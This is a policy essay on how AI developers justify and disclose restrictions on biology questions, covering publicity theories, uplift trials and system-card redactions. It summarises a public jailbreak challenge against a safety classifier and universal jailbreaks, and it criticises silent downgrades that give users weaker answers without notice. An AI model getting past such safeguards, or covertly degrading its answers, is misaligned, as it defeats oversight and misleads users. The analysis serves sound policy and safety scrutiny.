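A full explanation of why a question is dangerous may be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Explaining exactly how an attacker would use the answer gives the attacker a plan. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly discussed this conflict between explaining a rule and preventing harm as a problem for governments, which also make rules for reasons they cannot fully reveal.

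In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle behind an action, so the test is roughly whether someone could announce the principle without defeating its purpose. Passing doesn't prove a policy is just, since a sufficiently powerful tyrant can announce almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) illustrates another problem with the test, using the example of a police raid on the mafia. Announcing the date would ruin the raid, but that doesn't make the raid unjust, and the police can openly say they carry out surprise raids. However, almost any policy will pass if its defenders describe it vaguely enough.

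A developer can pass the publicity test at a reasonably informative level of detail. It can announce that it blocks help with the hardest steps of making a pathogen and that it won't say which steps those are, but it can't publish the wordings that get past its classifier. The philosopher David Luban argues that if making a policy public would defeat it, that is a sign of injustice only when people's reasons for defeating it are at least partly morally justifiable. Attackers who would use a published list to evade the classifier have no such reasons, but biologists would if they learned that the company had blocked their whole field to protect its reputation. A developer that hides such a motive is protecting itself from criticism it deserves.

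John Rawls asked for more than Kant did. Under his doctrine of public reason, people who exercise political power should justify it with reasons they can reasonably expect all citizens to endorse. He also wanted principles of justice to yield public rules, meaning that people can find out what the rules demand and verify whether others comply. These ideas concern the basic institutions of a society, so they apply to a software company only by analogy. A biologist who can't predict whether a question about a soap-like compound will trip a classifier doesn't really know the rule. Verification, however, need not involve individual cases. People can find out how much littering goes on without knowing who litters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A developer could similarly publish how often it blocks harmless questions in virology or toxicology without revealing what sets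 off a block.

Sometimes explaining a refusal would reveal the information it is meant to protect. Under American law, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, a reply known as a Glomar response. A developer faces the same problem if telling a user which detail made a question dangerous would confirm that the detail matters. According to the encyclopedia, such replies are compatible with Kant's test if the public can discuss the permitted grounds for them and there are procedural checks.

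The political theorist Dennis Thompson based a wider defence of secrecy on this kind of openness. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) attributes two conditions to him: the secrecy must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The second condition means that the public debates the policy of keeping certain things secret without seeing the things themselves. *Secret Law* (2018), a law-review article, proposes a similar principle for reform, "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law". Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that appealing to necessity does not make government secrecy politically legitimate. A developer that says only "this is too dangerous to publish" has therefore addressed only the first condition. It also has to let people debate what it withholds, who decides and for how long.

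People can argue about a secret only if they know there is one. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) develops the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow secrets, which people know exist, and deep secrets, whose existence they don't suspect. An employee who learns that her boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance can ask what happened there, but she has no reason to ask if she never hears of the meeting. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out.

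Most of the secrets behind biology restrictions are fairly shallow, because people know they exist. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections publicly, and a user who gets a visible refusal knows that the model is withholding something. A silent downgrade is a deeper secret, because a user who unknowingly gets a worse answer may rely on it or conclude that the model is bad at biology. The hidden safeguard of June 2026 created this problem in Claude Fable 5. An appeals process can't help users who don't know they were restricted. Pozen makes the same point about lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests, which work only for people who already know enough to file them.

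Pozen's main remedy is to require officials to disclose what types of action they have taken, for what reasons and by what process, while keeping the specific content secret. A developer that can't publish its threat model (its account of who might attack, and how) could still say:

- what kind of attack it is worried about and what level of skill it assumes
- whether tests found a dangerous ability or merely failed to rule one out
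- how often the safeguards stop harmless work, and in which fields
- who outside the company has examined the withheld evidence, and whether they agreed with the conclusion
- when it will review the restriction, and what result would lead it to lift the block

Little of this information would help anyone make a virus, but it would let a biologist object to something specific, such as a review date that keeps getting postponed.

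The choice of outsiders matters as much as their number. In one of Pozen's examples, the CIA is secretly planning to assassinate a foreign leader. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers might change the outcome, because their main duty is to enforce the law and they will not see the plan as intelligence officers do. A developer's biosecurity staff may also share assumptions, so it would make sense for the outside evaluators who see the evidence to include working biologists who think the restrictions go too far. In Germany, the majority and minority parties similarly take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* warns that overseers still depend on what the secret-keepers choose to show them.

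Publishing the evidence later gives the public another check. Poland, for example, reviews its classified documents every five years. A developer could review its evidence much sooner, because its assessment of a particular model goes out of date quickly. The biological information in the assessment may stay dangerous for much longer, though, so some evidence might never be safe to release.

### The right to decline a sale

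Voters can authorise officials to keep certain secrets within agreed limits, as *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* argues, at least when the public knows the secrets exist. AI developers lack this justification for secrecy because nobody elected them.

The company's best answer is that it needs no mandate because it is declining to sell part of a service, not governing anyone. A chemical supplier can turn away a suspicious-looking order without a hearing, and it would be odd to say that the customer had a right to the chemicals. An AI developer can't fine or imprison a biologist who disagrees with it, and the biologist is free to cancel the subscription. The developer's staff also have consciences, and outsiders would need a very strong reason to make them provide an answer they believe might contribute to mass death.

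Procedural duties could discourage caution, because a developer that blocks nothing has no refusals to explain and no appeals to hear. If the duties apply only to developers that refuse requests, the easiest way to meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions is to answer everything. Anyone who wants to impose such duties should therefore also ask permissive developers to explain why they answer what they do.

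The argument from free choice is convincing as long as the customer can go elsewhere. The common law has long made an exception for innkeepers and for carriers serving the general public, who generally had to accept any traveller able to pay if they had room. One traditional explanation is that someone turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and if they all block the same questions, a biologist who switches companies will get the same refusal. Some customers are tied to a supplier they did not choose, such as a hospital laboratory allowed to use only one company's model. Others have built months of analysis around a particular system.

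American managed care had the same weakness. Power had moved from patients and doctors to the managed care companies and the employers and governments that paid them. Sabin and Daniels took the public backlash as evidence that people were not satisfied with leaving accountability to the market, and concluded that private programmes had to earn legitimacy as public ones did. Holding an AI developer to quite the same standard would be excessive, because an insurer has taken premiums in return for care, and a refused cancer treatment usually matters far more than a refused answer about cell membranes. But a developer whose model becomes a routine part of laboratory work will find it harder to justify a lower standard on these grounds.

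Ownership does not justify unlimited secrecy. Companies protect much of what they know as trade secrets, which competitors may lawfully work out for themselves. *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets* (Dreyfuss, 2024) addresses information that stays hidden despite this and that the public needs, such as the algorithms and training data required to protect people's rights from AI-driven decisions. It discusses ways to require disclosure while still serving the legitimate aims of trade secrecy. A regulator could use the same reasoning to make a company disclose a classifier's error rates but not the classifier itself.

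Blocking a question improves safety most when no other model can answer it. That is also when the developer has the most market power, because a biologist who needs the answer has no substitute. The restrictions that are easiest to defend on safety grounds are therefore often the ones that developers most need to explain.

A company owes customers honest notice of a restriction, however much market power it has. Its right to decline a sale is fair to customers because they can buy elsewhere, but they can only do that if they know it has declined. A developer that silently substitutes a weaker answer can't rely on this right, because it has made the sale and misled the customer about what it sold.

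## Trials of how much AI helps with dangerous biology

To give users an honest reason for a restriction, a developer needs evidence that its model would help an attacker. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) stopped being reassuring once models began to beat experts on them. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. On the same kind of test, Anthropic's Claude went from below the experts' level to comfortably above it within a year. But someone with no laboratory experience may get little help from a model that answers such questions well. Uplift trials therefore test the person and the model together.

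### How an uplift trial works

Each participant attempts a task that is safe to practise but stands in for part of the work of making a biological weapon. Some participants get an AI model as well as the internet, and a control group gets only the internet. The control group lets researchers estimate how many participants would have succeeded without the AI model. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that any imbalance in ability or determination is due to chance. They also set the criteria for success in advance. Ideally, scorers do not know which group the work came from, because a scorer who expects AI to help may be generous to the AI group.

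Luck can still affect the results, especially in a small trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

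After a second attempt, four of the five in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three, although the successes it describes add up to two. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, which makes the totals hard to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the study a pilot and think such work should concentrate on how people use AI, not on statistical significance. By studying use, they found that in an early version of the set-up, ChatGPT, which could take video and audio, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

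Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval to show how much luck could have affected a result. If a trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. For most purposes, readers can treat the interval as the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers divide the AI group's success rate by the control group's, an interval from 0.9 to 1.1 would mean that AI made little difference, while one from 0.2 to 5 would leave the effect largely unknown. Both include 1, the value for no effect, so a news report could describe either as "no significant difference".

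The best-known early trials, from 2024, tested planning on paper. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with a language model and plans written with the internet alone. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Much better models have long since replaced those tested in both studies.

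### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

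Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, which was completing three core tasks that together approximate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless and could not replicate by itself. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, a ratio between the two rates of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters, but also with AI more than doubling it.

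The task-by-task rates in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Task | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
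| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The interval is so wide because very few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to do so. They later calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

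There were some signs that AI helped. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. More of them also succeeded, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80% with AI against 63% without), but excluding the others weakens random assignment's protection against bias. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a single advantage near the start of a task can show up at many steps.

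The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned at the outset. The model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies in that range. For the three core tasks alone, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, which Active Site quotes, rounded, in its summary. One account of the trial may therefore say that AI made novices slightly worse, and another that it made them about 40% better. Both figures are in the paper, but the researchers had committed in advance only to the first.

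The participants' experience suggests why the models did not help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices would struggle to notice these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models, and those who used AI the most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

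### Novices at a computer

Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills typically did one long problem each, either with AI or with only the internet.

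AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. The interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, so luck is an unlikely explanation. On one test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% with only the internet, while experts with only the internet scored 22%.

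The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, a model alone scored 49%, while novices who could consult several models scored 25%. People can improve their scores on tests like these just by copying what the model tells them, so part of the measured gain reflects how good the models are at the questions. An attacker also has to make the answer work in a laboratory. AI did not help on only one set of problems, which asked for a long virology design and gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start. Novices without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. This is weak evidence because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it may mean that on the other problems AI mostly saved people the trouble of finding the right source.

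Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because participants who mentioned no problem may not have tested the safeguards, and many of the test questions look like ordinary science. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model that launched with ASL-3 classifiers.

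Both studies of novices used models from around mid-2025, including several of the same ones. In one study, AI clearly improved what beginners could write about biology. The other was a much larger trial, and it did not establish that AI improved what beginners could make.

### Biologists with doctorates

A trained biologist is more likely to spot a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. Most recent evidence about such people comes from developers' own tests. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by giving biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a known virus. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the procedure fail. The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6.

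Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one still contained two critical mistakes. The company reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group, which had only six people. It does not say whether it assigned people to the groups at random. Such averages can be noisy. In an earlier trial, ten biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical mistakes, one fewer than the group that later used Opus 4.6. The difference may be luck, or it may be because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Mythos Preview working without a biologist averaged 4.0 critical mistakes over five attempts, about the same as the biologists who used it.

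In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Expert graders found no plan that was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. The exercise had no control group, so it gave some evidence of the plans' quality but could measure the model's contribution only through the graders' impressions, and such impressions vary. When Anthropic had three chemical weapons experts rate Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero.

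The exercise that worried Anthropic most had a benign purpose: designing a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Anthropic described it in June 2026. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, spent 16 hours on the task with Claude Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Independent experts estimated that work of this standard would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

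The company called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might replace scarce expertise. But every team had the model, so nobody can say how far ahead the specialists would have been without it, and the estimate of working days is an expert's guess. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists'. Specialists still noticed things the model had missed, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that act on connected pathways.

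In the April tests, several experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them pointed out that people are also worst at recognising mistakes outside their own field, so they may overrate the help they get there. The novices in Cambridge had the same problem more severely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts would include a microbiologist who moves into plant disease and a trained scientist who moves into weapons work.

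### Why people read the same trials in opposite ways

Part of the disagreement over the Cambridge trial arises because its result can be expressed as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. Before the trial reported, biology experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25 and a gain of 15 points. The trial's confidence interval for the ratio runs up to 2.62, so it does not rule out the predicted ratio. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the difference anywhere from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7, which does rule out the predicted gain. A critic who says that the trial found no large benefit and a developer who says that AI might still more than double a novice's chances are therefore both describing the result accurately.

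The difference in percentage points is the better measure of added danger because it gives the share of attackers who would succeed only because of AI. But the difference observed in Cambridge applies to beginners with eight weeks. If a more able attacker had, hypothetically, a 30% chance of success without AI, a ratio of 2.6 would raise it to nearly 80%, though nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for such attackers. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do.

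One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, nevertheless considers the result very informative. It lowered some forecasts of the risk and established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That baseline would make a later trial that found a gain of 15 points much easier to interpret. This seems right, as long as later trials take place.

The age of the tested models is a second source of disagreement. Companies released four new frontier models while the Cambridge trial was running, and by the time the paper appeared, the models it tested were no longer the best available. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. Software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on the results can also make it more capable than the bare model tested in a trial, according to *Artificial intelligence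 and biosecurity*.

A newer model will probably help at least as much as an older one did, so a reassuring result becomes less useful with every release, while an alarming one mostly still applies. This favours the side that wants restrictions, whatever the truth about any particular model. METR proposes running large trials every six months, and says that skilled staff are in shorter supply than money. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost, but it took a team of four more than a year.

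The deepest disagreement is over whether novices or experts are the greater threat. There are far more novices, but they need a great deal of help, while a modest amount might get an expert past the last obstacle. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases that WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported as attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. The users were working scientists backed by institutions. The trials of people with doctorates are closer to their situation than the Cambridge trial is, but those trials went no further than written plans.

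State weapons programmes can employ specialists, and they may not need to get past a refusal. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Blocking a customer's question does not prevent this, so a developer should cite state programmes as a reason for the block only if it means their scientists who use the ordinary product.

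These distinctions affect which restriction a trial can justify. Anthropic has a threshold for novices, which led to the ASL-3 protections, and a higher one for models that could stand in for world-leading specialists in developing new chemical or biological weapons. The company judged that Mythos 5 was close to the higher threshold but below it, and because of that concern it added the broad biology classifiers to Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version. It is therefore a mistake to object to those classifiers because 73 out of 77 novices failed, or to defend them by talking about teenagers in garages, since the classifiers were added out of concern about specialist-level ability.

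### Thin evidence and the burden of proof

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, made the best-known case that the evidence was too thin. They argued that anyone claiming AI raises biological risk needs a credible account of how the harm would occur and a sound way to test that account. Most of the studies they examined fell short on one or the other, and they concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

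Much of the complaint about method does not apply to the Cambridge trial, which had random assignment, a registered outcome and scorers who did not know which group they were scoring. Its result also fits the review's conclusion fairly well, at least for novices and mid-2025 models. The complaint still applies to the expert tests, because they have tiny control groups or none and the company that sells the model runs them. How far outsiders can check these tests is a separate problem.

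Developers mostly reply that they cannot wait for better evidence. As with Opus 4, Anthropic would treat Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". METR adds that classifiers probably take a team of engineers months to build, so a company that starts building them only after a trial shows danger will be too late. Using them early also gives the company time to find their faults and reduce false positives.

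For a new and clearly more capable model, this is a reasonable reply, and Peppin and colleagues' review does not really answer it, because showing that a danger is unproven does not show that it is small. The reply becomes less convincing over time. A large trial takes more than a year to prepare and run, so compelling evidence to the contrary will hardly ever exist when a model comes out, and the developer then carries the assumption over to the next model. In September 2026, Anthropic kept the same protections for Mythos 5.1 because it judged the model generally more capable than earlier ones, which it had "conservatively treated" as having reached the lower threshold. It also kept the wider biology restrictions, while concluding that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

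Each of these decisions is defensible by itself, but together they mean that no test result the company is likely to get would lift a restriction. A developer that requires proof of safety before lifting a restriction should help pay for trials that could provide it, and should say beforehand what result would change its mind. The industry has provided some funding through the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, which helped pay for the Cambridge trial.

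### Claims the trials can support

A developer can fairly tell the public that novices with mid-2025 models answered hard biology questions much better than novices without them. It can also say that PhD biologists wrote better protocols with Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, but it should add that none of the protocols was complete. And it can say that nobody has shown current models to be safe in the hands of a skilled person with a laboratory.

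A developer cannot accurately say that AI enables anyone to make a virus, because about 95% of the novices who had AI and a fully equipped laboratory failed to complete the core tasks with a harmless virus. It also cannot say that AI multiplies a novice's chances by 2.6, because that number is the top of a range that extends well below 1. Critics make a similar error when they say the trial proved AI useless to attackers.

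Even the claims these trials support don't show how much a restriction prevents. The trials mostly compare people who have AI with people who have none, usually with the safeguards switched off. A restriction takes away much less than all AI help, because the attacker it stops can still use the rest of the product, other companies' models and open-weight models. Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. That is a sensible way to find out how much AI has changed the danger since then, but it overstates what one company's refusals can prevent in 2026.

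The closest available comparison is between the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups. Fable 5's fallback is an Opus model, so the gap between these groups roughly shows how much help a trained biologist loses by getting the fallback. The gap was about two critical mistakes out of a possible 18, and the company claims statistical significance only for the advantage over the internet-only group.

Researchers could test a restriction directly by randomly giving some participants the unrestricted model and the others the restricted one plus any open models they liked. According to METR, adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place. The trial could also show which kinds of question account for any difference between the groups. At present, a developer can cite evidence for keeping some abilities away from some people, but it has no trial result to offer a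 biologist who asks why a question about saponin is restricted.

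## What developers disclose about the threat and what they withhold

When no trial has tested the restriction itself, a biologist who wants evidence for a block must rely on what the developer publishes. The main source is the system card, which a company releases with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 when it released the models on June 9.

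Anthropic's higher threshold, now called CB-2, covers help with new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The evidence comes partly from exercises with people, such as the one on defending rice, and partly from automated tests of the model alone. These include virology troubleshooting questions, longer virology tasks, RNA sequence design, and an attempt to get past DNA order screening. The table draws on both the card and the company's redacted 2025 report on its safeguards.

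| Subject | What a reader can check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The wording, and Anthropic's verdict on each | How much each test counted towards the verdict |
| Exercises with people | Number of teams, hours allowed, graders' conclusions | The work that the graders saw |
| Automated tests | Names, scores, some human scores for comparison | Most questions, the input data, the model's answers, much of the grading |
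| Attacks on the safeguards | Number of testers, hours spent, pass marks | Most of the questions |
| Threat model | The attacker's assumed skill, and how long they would need help | The weapons and the steps that worry the company most |

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers with novel weapons. By August 2026, Anthropic had changed this to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the older wording, the company's own remark about well-resourced attackers would seem to put Mythos 5 over the threshold. The new wording may well be better, since almost any capable model significantly helps somebody. But "not crossed" may refer to different tests in earlier and later documents.

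### A redacted account of the safeguards

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections that launched with Claude Opus 4. It mainly considers an attacker who has little training and needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such an attacker would need a universal jailbreak, one that works on most dangerous questions in a field and still produces detailed, accurate answers. Anthropic therefore tried to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, and it invited people to look for one.

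In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifier on the first question, but only four got past it on all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 hours on average.

Figures this detailed let readers catch mistakes. Anthropic scored the jailbroken answers for detail and wrote that answers from an unguarded model scored "consistently much higher". Its table supports this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 and the unguarded ones 4.4. Across all eight, the jailbroken answers scored about 70% as high as the unguarded ones. The company concedes that contestants had no reason to improve an answer once it passed.

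The contest also used an earlier and larger classifier than the one Anthropic deployed, and it concerned chemical weapons. The classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic acknowledges the difference in classifiers and warns that the deployed system might be less robust.

Anthropic admits that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Instead, it set a qualitative goal of putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon. This admission is useful to biologists whose requests are blocked, because they might otherwise assume that the redacted passages contain a probability estimate.

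### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's documents resemble Anthropic's. In July 2025 the company applied its stricter biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It also publishes test scores but keeps most of the questions private.

The two companies differ more in what outsiders have published about their models. SecureBio, a non-profit that designs biosecurity tests, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release and published its own report on GPT-5.5, so readers can compare two accounts of that model. Anthropic let outside groups examine a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, for dangers such as the model acting on its own. It disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks behind its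 broadest restrictions.

Google has sometimes published safety information after releasing a model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Its later safety reports state a conclusion about the risk from chemical and biological weapons and describe the testing fairly briefly.

Each company also defines its own thresholds, so readers can't use the companies' verdicts to judge which model is the most dangerous. They can better compare models by their scores on a shared test, such as the virology troubleshooting test in Anthropic's card. SecureBio designed that test, and other developers use it too.

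### A biologist's objection

Days after the launch of Fable 5, an anonymous biologist criticized this kind of evidence in a guest post, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist went through the automated tests in the system card and asked what data went into them, what settings Anthropic used, what the model answered and how its answers were graded. The biologist accepted that the tests "could be perfectly fine" but objected that, without this information, outsiders can't judge whether they measure biological risk.

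The biologist doubted, among other things, that a multiple-choice virology exam has much to do with danger. Anthropic had made a similar point about quizzes in 2025, and the Cambridge trial supports both views.

The biologist then examined BioMysteryBench, which outsiders can inspect. Anthropic had released this set of problems in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, two months earlier. Within an hour the biologist had found several apparent errors. One problem was to identify the human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. Another was to find the sample that contained a particular contaminant, but the sample in the answer key matched an unrelated fungus and showed no sign of that contaminant. In a third, the "complete species name" in the key was not the name of a species.

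The biologist did not check every problem, used an AI model to solve at least two of them, and acknowledged that some of the criticisms might be wrong. The post's sponsor, Mechanize, sells tests and training environments to AI companies, and the post relies on essays by the company's founders. These ties are relevant, but they don't refute factual errors such as the confusion of mouse genes with human ones.

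The errors are embarrassing, but they do not suggest that Anthropic exaggerates the danger. If an answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the mark and looks weaker than it is. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this kind of mistake would make the model look safer. Two of the biologist's examples are exceptions, because the supposedly correct answer listed the samples in numerical order, which a model could guess. Mostly, though, the errors are evidence about how carefully the company checks its work, which is how the biologist used them.

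In the post, the biologist also argues that all technology is dual-use and that anyone who calls one technology uniquely dangerous has to prove it. That argument is mainly about government regulation, which can halt a whole field, and a company needs less proof to decline to answer a question. But lawyers distinguish the burden of persuading a court from the burden of producing evidence for it to consider, and the second fits developers well. Only Anthropic can run its models without safeguards at will or read what its users ask, so outsiders can't produce the evidence for either side. The company can reasonably act on weak evidence, but it should disclose how weak that evidence is.

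### What secrecy protects

Developers reply that publishing some of this evidence could enable misuse. Anthropic withheld the details of its threat models "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". The concern is reasonable, and it also applies to some of the tests, since a set of questions on evading DNA screening, with correct answers, would be close to instructions for doing it.

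Publishing test questions can also make scores unreliable, because AI companies train their models on text from the internet and a model may have already seen the questions. SecureBio therefore keeps some of its tasks from everyone, including the companies it works with, and puts unique strings of text in the others to detect leaks. It gives developers only summary scores so that they can't train a model to do well on particular tasks.

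Neither reason applies to the number of questions, the time and computing power a model had, how often graders agreed, or how much the results varied. Anthropic gave such details for the RNA design test in the Mythos 5.1 card. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments used to measure a model's output). Its human competitors could spend two to three hours. A million tokens cost about $50, and a specialist's time would cost several times that, so the model might have done better with a larger budget. Outsiders spotted this possible flaw from the settings alone, and publishing those settings doesn't help attackers.

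Developers also withhold information for commercial reasons. The 2025 safeguards report omits company secrets, material that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses, and the notice at the front does not give the amount omitted in each category. In a later report, Anthropic explained that it removes commercially sensitive text when "any commensurate public benefit" would not justify what publication would reveal. Anthropic therefore judges the public benefit of publishing text whose release would harm it commercially.

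SecureBio's own rule is better because SecureBio promises to say whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions and doesn't let developers redact unfavourable findings. A developer could easily make the same promise about its own redactions. It could also publish a harmless version of each test, built the same way around a safe organism, so that biologists could judge the method without seeing the dangerous questions.

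### Warnings as advertising

When a developer withholds evidence of a threat, people may also suspect that the warning is marketing, since a company that says its product is too dangerous to release is telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. A news story carried by WDBO mentioned that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its September 2026 threat report.

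Developers have been accused of restricting models for publicity since at least 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Some researchers said it was seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares this with Anthropic's decision in 2026 not to release Mythos Preview to the public. He calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the worry was highly reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what it had.

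People who think such warnings are hype often cite GPT-2. The case shows that a company can be wrong about a danger, but it is weak evidence of motive, since a sincere company and a cynical one could both have released the model in stages. OpenAI lifted the restriction after nine months, whereas Anthropic has not lifted its ASL-3 protections.

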